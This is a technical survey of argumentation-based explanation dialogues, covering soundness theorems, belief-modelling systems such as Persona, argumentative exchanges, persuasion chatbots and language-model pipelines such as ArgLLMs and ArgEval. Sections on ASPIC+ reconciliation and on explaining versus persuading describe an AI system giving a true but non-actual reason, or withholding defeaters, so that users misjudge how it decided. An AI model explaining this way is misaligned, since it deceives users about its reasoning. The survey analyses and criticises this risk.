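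The last row also deletes a premise of the explainee's objection at move 7, that the update cannot have failed. The robot never answered this objection, yet the dialogue counts as a success.

An argumentation semantics gives a different verdict. The dialogue contains five arguments. DR-Arg's symmetric definition of conflict produces the following graph, in which each double arrow is a conflict:

Move 2 (the robot is offline) ↔ Move 3 (it is not offline) ↔ Move 4 (the app's message is wrong)

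Move 6 (the app is outdated) ↔ Move 7 (the update did not fail)

Every argument has at least one attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. The four preferred extensions are moves {2, 4, 6}, {2, 4, 7}, {3, 6} and {3, 7}, and no argument belongs to all of them. Claims c and d are therefore unsettled under the semantics, although DR-Arg counts their explanations as successful.

The result is empty partly because conflict is treated as symmetric. Suppose instead that an argument attacks another only if its claim contradicts the other's claim or one of its premises. Moves 2 and 3 still attack each other, but move 4 now attacks move 3 without being attacked in return, and move 7 does the same to move 6. The outcome then depends on the status of d, which the robot used as a premise at move 4 and justified with f at move 6.

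| Reading of the conflicts | Grounded extension | Is "the robot is offline" accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Empty | No |
| One-way, with d as a premise in its own right | Moves 2, 4 and 7 | Yes |
| One-way, with d resting on f | Move 7 | No |

In the second row, the robot wins on c even though its reason for d has been defeated. In the third row, the objection to f also defeats the argument at move 4, which leaves moves 2 and 3 in a stalemate. Modgil favors this kind of reading. In Modgil's system, a speaker who answers "why?" about a premise is then committed to the reason instead of the premise.

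Vasileiou and colleagues can answer that the dialogue aims at understanding, not at settling who is right. The explainee's knowledge base only represents what they think the explainer believes, so they have no reason to resist the explainer's corrections. If the robot says that its app's last update failed, the robot believes this, and the user was wrong to expect otherwise. On this interpretation, deleting the user's rule about updates makes sense even if the rule is true of the phone.

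This position is coherent, but it limits what a system may tell its users, because "success" does not mean that the robot has answered their objections. A system could make this clear by listing the objections that remain unanswered. The same interpretation is another reason to leave borrowed premises out of the update, since they do not show what the explainer believes.

### Dialogues with soundness proofs

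Other dialogue systems are designed to settle whether a claim stands, and some have been proved sound. Henry Prakken's 2005 system for persuasion dialogues, as Modgil describes it, works out the result from the pattern of replies by labelling each move "in" or "out". A move is in if every reply that attacks it is out, and the proponent is winning if the opening claim is in. Asking "why?" counts as an attack because the other party then has to give a reason, but conceding a point does not.

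Under this method, the explainer loses the nine-move example. Move 7 is in because nobody replied to it, so move 6 is out. This leaves the question at move 5 without an adequate answer, so move 5 is in, move 4 is out, move 3 is in and move 2 is out. One extra reply at move 8, such as the argument against g mentioned earlier, would reverse every label.

Because the labels can change so easily, Prakken's theorem applies only to "logically perfect" play, in which both parties make every legal reply. In such play, the topic is labelled "in" if and only if the grounded extension of the theory built up in the dialogue contains an argument for it, so the proponent wins exactly when the claim is acceptable. The theorem also assumes that preferences between arguments are fixed.

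Fan and Toni prove soundness for their assumption-based dialogues. Everything the participants contribute goes into one pool, and the dialogue succeeds if its claim is acceptable given that pool. The basic result works as follows:

1. Each contribution must build on an earlier one. Participants finish constructing an argument before anyone attacks it, and the side defending the claim pursues one line of defense at a time.
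2. The contributions form a tree, with some nodes supporting the claim and others opposing it. These are roles, not people, and a participant can contribute to both sides.
3. The first check is that participants have used everything in the pool wherever the rules allow. This ensures that the tree is not missing an attack that the pool could produce.
4. The second check is that the supporting side has answered every completed argument against it.
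5. The third check is that the supporting side does not rely on any assumption that it also attacks.
6. A tree that passes these checks corresponds to a type of proof tree from earlier work on assumption-based argumentation. Known theorems about those trees then show that the claim is in the grounded extension.

The running example comes from the film *Twelve Angry Men*. Two jurors argue that a boy is innocent, assuming that the trial has not proved him guilty. Two arguments attack this assumption, each assuming that one of the witnesses is believable. The jurors answer that the second witness contradicted the first, and that the second has poor eyesight. Nothing in the pool attacks these facts, so the claim of innocence is grounded. The jurors have discredited one witness on the word of another whom they also consider unreliable, but this does not affect the result, because nobody raised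 it and soundness depends entirely on what the participants say.

If assumption a is the contrary of b and b is the contrary of a, the two sides could attack each other forever and never pass the first check. Fan and Toni also allow a protocol that bars repeated attacks so that such a dialogue can end, but this guarantees only that the claim is admissible. The supporting side can defend it, but the opposing side may be able to defend its own position equally well. They prove a third result, using an extra test of the opposing arguments, for the ideal semantics, which is stricter than admissibility but less strict than the grounded semantics. All three results extend to dialogues that explore several lines of defense at once, where one successful line is enough.

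None of these checks requires participants to reveal everything they know, or even to be truthful. A claim can therefore be acceptable given the pool but not given what the participants have withheld. Fan and Toni also leave open completeness, which would mean that every acceptable claim has a dialogue that passes the checks. Other researchers have criticized the first check because participants may have to repeat contributions that add nothing to the pool. Fan and Toni consider the proof worth this small drawback and suggest that software could make the repetitions automatically.

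In a third approach, the participants themselves test whether arguments are acceptable. In the system of Parsons and colleagues, a "thoughtful" agent asserts a claim only if it has an acceptable argument for it, and a skeptical agent accepts a claim only if it has such an argument. Each agent judges by its own beliefs and the other's public commitments, so a skeptical agent takes into account objections that it never states. The two agents can still reach different verdicts, because each has beliefs that the other cannot see.

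In *Properties and complexity of some formal inter-agent dialogues*, Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2003) add a "careful" agent, which asserts a claim unless it has a stronger argument for the opposite. Careful and thoughtful agents can each assert some claims that the other cannot. A careful agent may assert a claim even if a stronger argument defeats one of its premises, while a thoughtful agent may assert a claim despite a stronger argument for the opposite, provided that something defeats that argument. Both need more computation than a "confident" agent, which asserts anything it can find an argument for. Even finding an argument is harder once an agent combines its own beliefs with the other party's, because the combination may be inconsistent, and the agent then has to find premises that are consistent as well as sufficient. The same problem arises in DR-Arg whenever a party borrows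 premises for a refutation.

The result can also depend on how well the participants play. Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud examine this for their own protocols in *On the Outcomes of Formal Inter-agent Dialogues*. Prakken's condition of logically perfect play removes this dependence, but it requires far more moves than a person would make.

### A soundness theorem for ASPIC+ reconciliation

In classical logic, premises that entail a claim still entail it when more formulas are added. The repaired success proof relies on this because it uses only part of the explainer's knowledge base. An ASPIC+ version could not do the same, since added information can defeat an argument. Suppose the robot explains that it is offline because a status check found an expired license, but does not mention that it considers the status check unreliable. The claim is acceptable given what the robot has said but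 not given everything it believes, so the explanation misrepresents the robot's reasoning even though each statement is accurate.

A soundness theorem for ASPIC+ reconciliation would have to cover both parties' theories, meaning their rules, premises and preferences. It could take this form: if a dialogue upholds φ, then φ is a justified conclusion, under the chosen semantics, of both the explainer's full theory and the explainee's updated theory. The condition on the explainer's theory would ensure that the explanation is faithful to the explainer, and the condition on the explainee's theory would ensure that the explainee can follow it. Fan and Toni's theorem covers only what the participants have said, so it does not directly establish that either condition holds.

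Such a theorem would need at least three conditions:

- **Disclosure.** The explainer has to reveal any argument in its own theory that defeats part of the explanation, together with its answer to that argument. Fan and Toni's first check would have to apply to everything the explainer holds, not just to the pool.
- **Preferences.** The update rule has to state which rules and preferences the explainee adopts, as well as which premises. If the robot trusts its log more than the app and the explainee's picture of the robot has them the other way around, the same arguments can lead to opposite conclusions. The dialogue therefore needs a move for stating preferences, as Fan and Toni note in discussing how to extend their work to ASPIC+.
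- **Consistency.** The updated theory has to meet the conditions for the rationality postulates. Two theories may each meet them and still fail when combined, for example if one has "the license is valid" as an axiom and the other has "the license has expired". Nobody can attack an axiom, so the update itself would have to remove one of them.

The theorem could not also guarantee that every terminated dialogue succeeds, as DR-Arg's theorem does, because a badly chosen statement can undercut an explanation that was working. A more realistic second result would be that whenever φ is justified in the explainer's theory, some dialogue upholds it.

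Parts of this already exist. ASPIC+ generalizes assumption-based argumentation, so Fan and Toni's dialogues are also ASPIC+ dialogues, restricted to those without preferences. A builder who accepts this restriction can use their soundness theorem for the pool but must still add the disclosure condition and an update rule. With preferences, the closest candidate is Modgil's conjecture that the labels on the moves agree with preferred semantics under logically perfect play. Modgil's protocol for this case prevents circular disputes by barring the opponent from repeating an attack that the proponent has already answered. But the conjecture, too, concerns only what the participants have said, so proving it would not show that the explanation is faithful to everything the explainer holds.

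## Choosing what to say next to a particular person

DR-Arg's fixed order of priority does not depend on who is asking, so a beginner and an expert get the same answers if they make the same moves. Suppose the household robot has two arguments for being offline: its license has expired, and the router has lost power. A user who has just unplugged the router only needs to hear that the robot connects through it. Someone who believes the router is working may find the argument about the license easier to follow. The robot needs an estimate of what the user believes and a rule for using that estimate to choose between the arguments.

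### How Persona estimates a person's beliefs

Work on such estimates began with persuasion. Hadjinikolis et al. (2013), in *Opponent Modelling in Persuasion Dialogues*, used an agent's past experience to fill in its model of an opponent. The exact calculation grows exponentially, so they approximated it by random simulation. *Modelling the Persuadee in Asymmetric Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (Hunter, 2015) covers systems that try to persuade someone to eat better or exercise more. Only the system presents arguments, and it chooses them using a model of the user that it updates during the dialogue.

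*Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025) introduces Persona, which estimates a person's beliefs from an exchange of deductive arguments. Persona starts with a finite list of basic statements. Each possible model of the person assigns true or false to every statement, so three statements give eight possible models. Persona gives every model the same probability at first and updates the probabilities whenever either party presents an argument.

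Let p(A) be the probability that the person gives to argument A. Let P(A) be the total probability that Persona currently gives to the models in which all of A's premises are true. The new probability of a model m is

p(A) × P(m) / P(A) if A's premises are all true in m,

(1 − p(A)) × P(m) / (1 − P(A)) if they are not.

The models that fit the argument therefore have a total probability of p(A), and the others have a total of 1 − p(A). Within each group, the models' relative probabilities stay the same.

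People state a confidence, written σ, which Persona converts into p(A). The conversion draws on prospect theory, a psychological theory according to which people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. It has two parameters for each person. The first, s, is the confidence they state when they think an argument is as likely to be true as false. The second, r, is 1 or more and measures how closely their answers cluster around s. The conversion is

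p = ½ + ½ × ((σ − s) / (1 − s))^(1/r) if σ is above s,

p = ½ − ½ × ((s − σ) / s)^(1/r) otherwise.

In the published example, σ is 0.6, s is 0.5 and r is 1.5. The fraction is then 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Raising it to the power 1/1.5 gives about 0.34, and half of that is 0.17, so p is about 0.67. The same answer would mean something else coming from another person:

| s | r | Probability behind a stated confidence of 0.6 |
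|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.79 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.43 |

The person in the last row says 0.7 when undecided, so 0.6 expresses mild doubt.

The example continues with three basic statements, a, b and c, which give eight models with a starting probability of 0.125 each. The agent argues for a from the premises b and b → a, which are both true in two of the models. After the update, these two models have a probability of 0.335 each, or 0.67 together, and the other six have 0.055 each. The person then argues for ¬a from ¬c and ¬c → ¬a, with a probability of 0.9. This raises the two models that fit the person's argument to 0.45 each and lowers the two that fit the agent's to about 0.038 each, so the probability of the agent's argument falls from 0.67 to less than 0.08.

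The update always sets an argument's probability to the person's latest rating, however much earlier evidence pointed the other way. A single rating also doesn't show which premise the person doubts, and an explainer needs to know this to support the right one. Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024), in *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues*, acknowledge this problem in an earlier version of the system. They also assume that people's ratings are consistent and well calibrated. The moves of a DR-Arg dialogue can reveal the doubted premise, because a person who asks "why b?" has identified it.

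### Does Persona predict what people believe?

Tang and colleagues recruited 200 people for their 2025 study and kept the data from 184. An assistant called Blitzcrank argued that a fictional venue, Luminara Gardens, would suit a company team-building event. Participants completed four or five rounds. In each round, they read an argument, rated their confidence in it on a five-point scale, and chose one of three counterarguments. They then ranked four possible views of the venue from most to least likely.

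Persona predicted these rankings using, for each person, whichever of 72 combinations of s and r best fitted that person's earlier rankings. Tang and colleagues compared it with two simpler versions and with two methods based on Hunter's work. The table shows how often the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of at least 0.75. With four views to rank, a prediction reaches this threshold only if it is exactly right or has one pair of neighboring views swapped. A random order would reach it one time in six.

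| Method | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 37.5% | 39.1% | 40.8% | 46.7% |
| Same s and r for everyone | 35.3% | 35.9% | 33.7% | 45.1% |
| Plain Bayesian update, without s and r | 32.6% | 35.3% | 38.0% | 45.1% |
| Hunter's method | 26.1% | 25.0% | 24.5% | 33.7% |
| Hunter's method, also using attacks between arguments | 24.5% | 26.6% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

Persona did significantly better than both of Hunter's methods in every round. It also beat its simpler versions in rounds two to four, sometimes narrowly, but not in round five (p = 0.640 against shared parameters and 0.426 against the plain update).

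Most of the advantage over Hunter's methods probably comes from the confidence ratings. In the form that Tang and colleagues tested, Hunter's methods treat every argument as fully believed and rule out all models in which its premises fail. Persona's simpler versions use the ratings and also beat Hunter's methods in every round. Fitting s and r to each person added less.

In a second test, on how strongly participants believed particular arguments, Persona clearly beat another of Hunter's methods but was not significantly better than the plain Bayesian update (p = 0.569). Using the same s and r for everyone was worse than not using them.

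The study tested whether Persona could predict beliefs, not whether it led to better explanations. Tang and colleagues ran it on dialogues they had already collected, so its estimates never influenced what Blitzcrank said. Few people would rank four views after every exchange in an ordinary conversation. Computing time could also be a problem. Persona took about 0.6 seconds for each combination of s and r, so trying all 72 would take about 43 seconds per person. The number of possible models doubles with each added statement and passes a million at 20 statements.

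Persona also estimates something different from what DR-Arg needs. Its ratings show whether the person thinks an argument is true, not whether they think the explainer believes it. To combine the two, a builder should ask "How sure are you that the robot believes this?" instead of "How convincing is this?"

### Choosing an argument by its effect

*Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (Rago, Li and Toni, 2023) studies how to choose which argument to give. In an argumentative exchange, each party has a private graph in which arguments attack or support one another. Each argument has a base score from 0 to 1, which is its strength before the party considers any other arguments. The parties take turns adding attacks and supports to a shared graph, which contains no scores. A party that learns a new argument from the shared graph chooses its own base score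 for it.

A formula then works out each argument's final strength. The one that Rago and colleagues use in their examples first combines the attackers, so that two attackers with strengths x and y have a joint strength of x + y − xy. It does the same for the supporters. If an argument has base score v, joint attack strength v⁻ and joint support strength v⁺, its final strength is

v − v × (v⁻ − v⁺) if the attack is at least as strong as the support,

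v + (1 − v) × (v⁺ − v⁻) if the support is stronger.

A party is for the decision if the decision's final strength in that party's own graph is above 0.5, and against it if the strength is below 0.5. The conflict is resolved when both parties are on the same side.

Rago and colleagues give an example with letters for arguments, which could be about whether to recommend a film:

| Argument | Machine: base score → final strength | Person: base score → final strength |
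|---|---|---|
| e: the film is worth recommending | 0.7 → 0.336 | 0.6 → 0.712 |
| a: the acting is poor (attacks e) | 0.8 → 0.92 | 0.8 → 0.32 |
| b: the script is good (supports e) | 0.4 → 0.4 | 0.2 → 0.6 |
| c: critics disliked the lead actor (supports a) | 0.6 → 0.6 | Unknown to them |
| d: the acting is meant to look stiff (attacks a) | Unknown to it | 0.6 → 0.6 |
| f: the script won a prize (supports b) | Unknown to it | 0.5 → 0.5 |

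The machine is against recommending the film and the person is for it. After they have added a, b and c to the public graph, the person can reply with d or f. The stronger argument is d, but only f changes the machine's position. If the machine learns d and gives it the same score as the person does, the strength of e in its graph rises only from 0.336 to 0.42, so it remains against the recommendation. If it learns f instead, the strength rises to 0.546 and it now favours the recommendation. The reply f has more effect because the machine had little support for b, while a had a supporter that offset the attack from d.

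Rago and colleagues compare three ways of choosing:

- A shallow agent presents its strongest arguments directly for or against the decision, all in one turn. This resembles a one-shot explanation.
- A greedy agent adds one argument per turn, choosing the strongest that helps its side anywhere in the public graph.
- A counterfactual agent tries out each available argument on the public graph, using its own scores, and adds the one that shifts the decision most.

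In the example, a greedy person would choose d and a counterfactual person would choose f. None of these agents estimates the other party's scores. The counterfactual agent in effect assumes that the other party would score the arguments the same way it does. Rago and colleagues suggest adding a model of the person in future work.

They tested the behaviors in simulations, with 1,000 runs for each setting. Each run started from a random graph of 30 arguments in which half the links were attacks. Each party received 15 of these arguments, with random base scores and one of four strength formulas. The two parties started on different sides. The simulated person had a confirmation bias that lowered their score for each new argument by a fixed amount. The machine gave the same base score to everything it learned from the person.

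The table gives the main results for a confirmation bias of 0.2. The simulated person stayed silent in the first row and was counterfactual in the others. The last column is the share of conflicts resolved multiplied by the share of those in which the person ended up agreeing with the machine.

| Machine | Base score it gave the person's arguments | Conflicts resolved | Arguments exchanged in resolved conflicts | Person came round, as a share of all runs |
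|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, up to four arguments | – | 8.6% | 3.3 | 8.6% |
| Greedy | 0 | 18.8% | 7.2 | 14.9% |
| Greedy | 0.5 | 42.2% | 6.7 | 13.3% |
| Greedy | 1 | 55.5% | 5.2 | 11.3% |
| Counterfactual | 0.5 | 48.4% | 7.4 | 20.1% |

A machine that trusted the person's arguments resolved far more conflicts, but mostly by changing its own position. The counterfactual machine persuaded the person more often than the greedy one did, so the strongest argument is not always the most effective. The counterfactual machine chose the contribution that would have moved the person most 50.5% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the greedy machine.

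Sending more arguments at once helped only up to a point. With no confirmation bias, a shallow machine resolved 5.4% of conflicts with one argument and 13.9% with up to four, but a fifth brought no improvement.

These results come from random graphs and simulated people, and they assume that both parties are truthful and agree on which arguments attack or support which others. They also measure agreement, which DR-Arg does not require.

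### Tailoring arguments to real people

The closest test with real people comes from research on persuasion. Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, built a chatbot that argued with British participants about abolishing university fees of £9,000 a year. The chatbot took the opposite side from each participant, and participants picked their replies from a menu.

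One version chose its counterarguments using a model of the participant's beliefs and concerns, such as student debt or fairness. Before each reply, it ran 1,000 simulations of how the conversation might continue. To build the model, Hadoux and colleagues had 80 people rate each of 146 arguments, and used personality tests from another 110 people to predict which concerns would matter to whom. The baseline version picked counterarguments at random.

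On a scale from −3 to 3, the 126 people who talked to the tailored version moved toward its side by an average of 0.162, and the 119 who talked to the baseline moved by 0.139. Only the first change was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the tailored version was more persuasive than the baseline. The tailored version also moved a slightly larger share of people away from its side, 41% compared with 37%. Hadoux and colleagues call the differences modest.

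In most of the conversations, the chatbot answered every argument the participant made. Under Dung's theory, these would be wins for the chatbot, yet the average movement in them was only about 0.2. A designer therefore cannot use the formal outcome of a dialogue to predict whether it will change anyone's mind.

### An objection to modeling the person

Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026), in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, deliberately avoid modeling the recipient of their system's reports. The system writes for someone taking over an unfinished task, as nurses do when shifts change. This person may not have been chosen yet and cannot answer questions before the report is due. Any model of their beliefs would be an estimate that nobody could verify, so nobody could verify whether a report based on it was right.

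The system reconciles two existing accounts of the task, an automatic log and the departing worker's notes. It records where each fact came from and flags contradictions, such as one patient listed in two rooms. It also removes outdated facts, such as a need for medicine that the patient has since received. A language model then writes the report.

Bishop and colleagues tested this on 13 unfinished tasks from a game loosely based on a hospital. They scored each report on how much searching it would save a hypothetical successor. The reports were about as useful as those a language model wrote directly from the log and notes, but contained much less misinformation. Nobody used the reports to take over a task, so the study cannot show how much a model of the recipient would have helped.

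The objection is strongest for a message written before anyone knows who will read it. In a dialogue, the person's replies can correct the estimate. Tang and colleagues could check Persona's predictions against what participants said they believed. DR-Arg limits this checking because only the explainee can ask questions, a restriction Vasileiou and colleagues plan to relax.

In one version of their report, Bishop and colleagues put outstanding needs and the locations required to meet them first, since these take the most effort to rediscover. This order relies on an assumption about what any successor would need. A reconciliation agent could choose its first message in the same way, then adapt to the person once they ask a question or raise an objection.

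### When explaining becomes persuading

An agent can use an estimate of someone's beliefs to find the fact they are missing, but also to find whatever will persuade them. Suppose the robot concluded that it was offline because the router had lost power, and only later noticed that its license had expired. If it predicts that the user will accept the license argument more readily, it may give that one instead. Every statement in its answer would be true, but the user would be wrong about how the robot reached its conclusion.

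Research on explanation already leans toward persuasion. Tang and colleagues plan to use their models of people to generate "more persuasive arguments". Rago and colleagues describe a disagreement as a "window for persuasion" and measure how often the machine's view prevails. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) points out that designers who want an AI system to build trust could care more about persuasion than about whether its answers are true.

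Rising trust can also be mistaken for success when nobody has checked whether the system deserves it. In the 2024 study by Tang and colleagues, average trust in Blitzcrank's arguments rose each round among participants who completed three rounds, from 0.51 to 0.66. The researchers count this in their system's favor. But the venue was fictional, so participants could not check the arguments against any facts, and the study had no comparison group.

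One defense of tailoring arguments to persuade someone is that persuasion can be good for them. Hadoux and colleagues describe a health adviser encouraging a student to join a program for quitting smoking. If the student fears anxiety, the adviser can mention free yoga classes, and if the student fears gaining weight, a different answer will help. Good explainers also adapt to their listeners. This defense is fair when people know that the system is meant to change their behavior, but someone who asks a robot why it did something expects to hear the actual reason.

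Rules that require honesty also don't prevent the robot in the example from mentioning the license. DR-Arg's explainer can support a claim only with formulas from its own knowledge base, and Rago and colleagues consider only truthful agents, but the robot follows such rules. DR-Arg's success theorem allows the robot's argument too, since it accepts any argument that entails the decision.

The chatbot in the university fees experiment had small effects, but it chose from a fixed stock of arguments. The result may therefore offer little reassurance about language models that write new arguments for each person.

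A designer can reduce the risk by having the agent choose the argument most likely to help the person work out how it reached its decision, whether or not they end up agreeing with it. The agent should also use only arguments that played a part in the decision. Enforcing this would require the agent to log its reasoning when it makes the decision, because a knowledge base may entail the decision in several ways without recording which one the agent used.

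## Connecting the dialogue to natural language

The dialogues described so far exchange formulas, but people object in ordinary sentences and expect ordinary sentences back. A system that talks to them has to do four things:

1. Turn the person's sentence into an argument.
2. Find the premise, inference or conclusion that the argument attacks.
3. Compute a reply in the formal system.
4. Put the reply into words.

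Language models usually translate between natural language and the formal dialogue. A solver, a program that checks formulas or evaluates argument graphs, computes the reply. Depending on the formalism, either the language model or the solver can find the attacks between arguments.

### One objection, step by step

Suppose the household robot has told its owner that it is offline because its license has expired. Its knowledge base contains four formulas:

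expired

expired → ¬online

outdated

outdated → ¬ok

As before, "outdated" means that the app is outdated, and "ok" means that it is working normally. The owner replies, "But the app says you're connected."

**Step 1.** The sentence states one fact and leaves the conclusion unsaid. To make an argument of it, the translator has to add the conclusion and the premises that lead to it:

⟨{app, ok, app ∧ ok → online}, online⟩

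**Step 2.** The solver finds these premises inconsistent with the robot's argument, so the owner has made a counterargument, which attacks the robot's conclusion. "I renewed the license last week" would have attacked a premise, and "You don't need a license for the Wi-Fi" would have attacked the step from the license to being offline.

In step 3, the solver looks for a minimal inconsistent set that combines the robot's formulas with the owner's premises. One such set is {outdated, outdated → ¬ok, ok}. The robot's formulas in this set support its reply, ⟨{outdated, outdated → ¬ok}, ¬ok⟩. Another set contains the formulas about the license, but the robot has already used that argument.

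In step 4, the language model writes, "The app is outdated, so you can't rely on what it shows." The sentence "The app is outdated, so I'm offline" would sound just as natural, but the robot never made that inference. A builder can catch some of these errors by having a second model translate the sentence back into logic and comparing the result with the solver's output.

### When the first step goes wrong

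The owner's sentence has at least three plausible translations, and only the last leads to a useful answer:

| What the translator writes | What the solver finds | What the robot can reply |
|---|---|---|
| app | No conflict | "Noted." |
| app, app → online; therefore online | A conflict with the robot's conclusion, but none with the outdated app | "My license has expired, so I'm offline even though the app says 'connected'." |
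| app, ok, app ∧ ok → online; therefore online | A conflict with the robot's conclusion, and another between "ok" and the outdated app | "The app is outdated, so you can't rely on what it shows." |

The literal translation in the first row loses the objection. The translation in the second row keeps it, but the robot cannot use what it knows about the app.

The proofs about a dialogue apply to its formal record, so a wrong translation can defeat every guarantee a builder has proved:

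- Termination relies on a finite supply of formulas. If the owner rephrases the objection and the translator invents a new symbol each time, the ban on repetition never applies and the dialogue can go on forever.
- Absence of deadlock means that a legal move exists, but the owner's sentence may not count as one. DR-Arg has no move for stating a fact that conflicts with nothing.
- Success becomes a property of the system's record of the owner. That record may entail that the robot is offline while the owner still sees no reason to think so.
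- Soundness depends on what is in the argument graph. If the objection is missing, the robot's claim can count as acceptable because nothing in the record attacks it.

Mirsky and colleagues make the same point in general terms: the formal layer's guarantees depend on how accurate and complete the extracted arguments are.

Even the correct translation commits the owner to "ok", which they never said. The robot could ask, "Are you assuming the app is working properly?", but DR-Arg would need an extra move to allow that question.

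### A language model proposes and a solver judges

In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) propose a general design in which a language model suggests arguments and the relations between them, and a formal solver determines which arguments are acceptable. Each argument links to the text it came from, so a person can check whether the model made it up. When a person changes the graph of arguments, the solver recalculates all the results.

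In the proposal's medical example, a system recommends medication X because the patient's symptoms match condition Y and X treats Y effectively. A physician adds that the patient has a contraindication, and the recommendation may change to avoiding X. The example also shows how much the translation from natural language into arguments matters. In the proposal, the contraindication attacks the argument that X treats Y effectively, but a drug can be effective and still be unsafe for a particular patient. The physician's point is better understood as an attack on the step from "effective" to "prescribe". The recommendation is the same either way, but under the proposal's translation, any other conclusion that relied on the drug's effectiveness would wrongly lose its support.

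*ABDA-NL* already divides the work in this way. When a user describes a new fact or rule in plain English, the language model must fill in a fixed form with the premises, the conclusion, the type and strength of the rule, and a glossary entry for every new symbol. A separate engine then builds the arguments and computes the grounded extension. The language model answers questions using the scenario's documents and a description of the engine's current results. The form prevents malformed proposals, and the glossary helps a user notice duplicate symbols, but neither can show that a well-formed rule means what the user intended.

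### How accurate is the translation?

Few figures exist on how accurately people's objections can be translated into structured arguments. As a rough guide, Besch and colleagues' assistive robot explained missing preconditions with about 79% accuracy, or 92% when it used its dictionary of unusual names. Its task was easier than translating a free-form objection, because the preconditions were already listed.

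Small error rates add up over a conversation. The explainee in the nine-move example asks two questions and raises two objections. If each translation independently had a 92% chance of being right, all four would be right about 72% of the time. If each had a 79% chance, all four would be right about 39% of the time.

Vasileiou and colleagues describe a similar problem in research on argumentative essays, where language models did well on individual subtasks but worse when one subtask fed into the next. They also note that existing benchmarks test isolated tasks, such as extracting arguments from a text, rather than multi-turn conversations. Anyone building such a system therefore has to measure accuracy on the actual task, using objections from real users and checking the translations by hand.

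### Argumentative language models

In 2025, Gabriel Freedman and colleagues introduced argumentative language models, or ArgLLMs, for deciding whether a claim is true. The language model writes an argument for the claim and one against it, and may then do the same for each of those arguments. It gives every argument a base score from 0 to 1. A formula then computes the claim's final strength, usually the one Rago and colleagues used in their example of argumentative exchanges. On claim verification, ArgLLMs performed about as well as ordinary step-by-step prompting.

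*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) turns the method into a web application for yes-or-no questions. Users can disagree by changing an argument's base score with a slider, adding an argument for or against another, or typing an objection that the system adds to the graph. Suppose a claim has a base score of 0.5, with a supporting argument at 0.4 and an attacking argument at 0.6. Its final strength is 0.4. If the user thinks the attacking argument is weak and lowers its score to 0.2, the claim's final strength rises to 0.6.

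The application allows up to four attackers and four supporters per argument, and limits graphs to two layers below the claim to avoid overloading users. Even so, the largest setting produces 73 arguments.

The arguments in these graphs are plain sentences with no formal logical structure. The language model labels one sentence as attacking another, and the formula cannot check that label. DR-Arg's solver can verify that two sets of formulas conflict, but only if the translator has written them correctly.

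### Where ArgEval falls below its base model

An ArgLLM builds a new graph for every question, so it can repeat a mistake that a user has already corrected. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) introduces ArgEval, which reuses its arguments across cases, and tests it on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumor.

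A language model first read four clinical guidelines and listed possible treatments, and the researchers kept nine of them. For each treatment, a language model then wrote arguments for and against, scored them, and stated when each one applies. For example, an argument against surgery applies if the tumor involves a critical brain structure or if the patient scores below 50 on a scale of general functioning. For a new patient, the language model only has to extract details such as age and tumor location from a written description. A program removes the arguments that do not apply and computes a score for each treatment.

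The test used 360 invented patients, giving 3,240 combinations of patient and treatment. An oncologist helped write and review the rules that labeled each combination "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended". The table shows how often the scores matched these labels. "Base model" means asking the language model directly for a score. "Adapted ArgLLMs" build a new graph for each patient and treatment.

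| Method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 87.75% | 86.30% |
| Adapted ArgLLMs, four versions | 84.29–86.76% | 82.16–86.17% |
| ArgEval, eight versions | 44.32–84.85% | 62.84–88.18% |

With gpt-oss-20b, every version of ArgEval did worse than the base model. With Qwen3-30B, two versions did better and six did worse. Dejl and colleagues suggest that ArgEval's results vary so much because a flaw in its general arguments affects every patient. Versions that let the language model set a treatment's starting score did especially badly, probably because a generally good treatment may be wrong for a particular patient.

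The match rate is also a lenient measure. A score from 0.5 to 1 matches the label "recommended", a score from 0.25 to 0.75 matches "maybe recommended", and a score from 0 to 0.5 matches "not recommended". If these ranges include their endpoints, a system that always answered 0.5 would match every label. On a separate measure of how well the scores ranked treatments, all eight versions of the adapted ArgLLMs beat their base models, but only four of the sixteen versions of ArgEval did. Both language models are small and have open weights, so stronger ones might do better.

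ArgEval's advantages are its cost and the lasting effect of corrections. Its most expensive version generated 2.29 million tokens (pieces of words), compared with at least 5.44 million for a base model and 19.89 million for the adapted ArgLLMs. To test corrections, the researchers took a version that matched 80.09% of the labels and corrected its recommendations for one patient. They made two changes:

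- They adjusted the scores of the arguments about a course of radiotherapy that the system had ranked too high.
- They rewrote the descriptions of two patient details that affect whether surgery is suitable.

The match rate over all patients rose to 87.84%, slightly above the base model's. The researchers chose this single correction themselves, so the result shows what is possible, not what a typical user would achieve.

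The second change fixed a translation error. ArgEval already had the right argument against surgery, but it failed to infer from the text that the argument applied to a patient with a tumor in the thalamus. As a result, the formal part worked correctly on incomplete information and recommended an unsuitable operation.

### What people take from a reply

After the robot explains that the app is outdated, the system has to estimate what the owner now believes. DR-Arg's update rule would remove as little as possible from its record of the owner's beliefs, in this case only the assumption that the app is working normally. In three experiments reported in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) found that people often change more than that.

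In the first experiment, 62 people explained conflicts in everyday situations. One conflict was between the general rule that worried people find it hard to concentrate and the fact that someone was worried but concentrated easily. About 83% of the classifiable explanations changed or dropped the rule instead of the fact, often by naming an exception such as a good way of coping with worry. In the third experiment, 60 people considered several specific cases of each rule. On average, they changed 2.14 or 2.87 beliefs in problems where one change was enough, and 3.81 where two were enough.

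A second experiment gave a similar result, with about 86% of revisions going beyond a change to the facts. But the explanations that participants read already described exceptions to the rules, and the researchers said the explanations came from a trustworthy source. This would have encouraged people to revise the rules.

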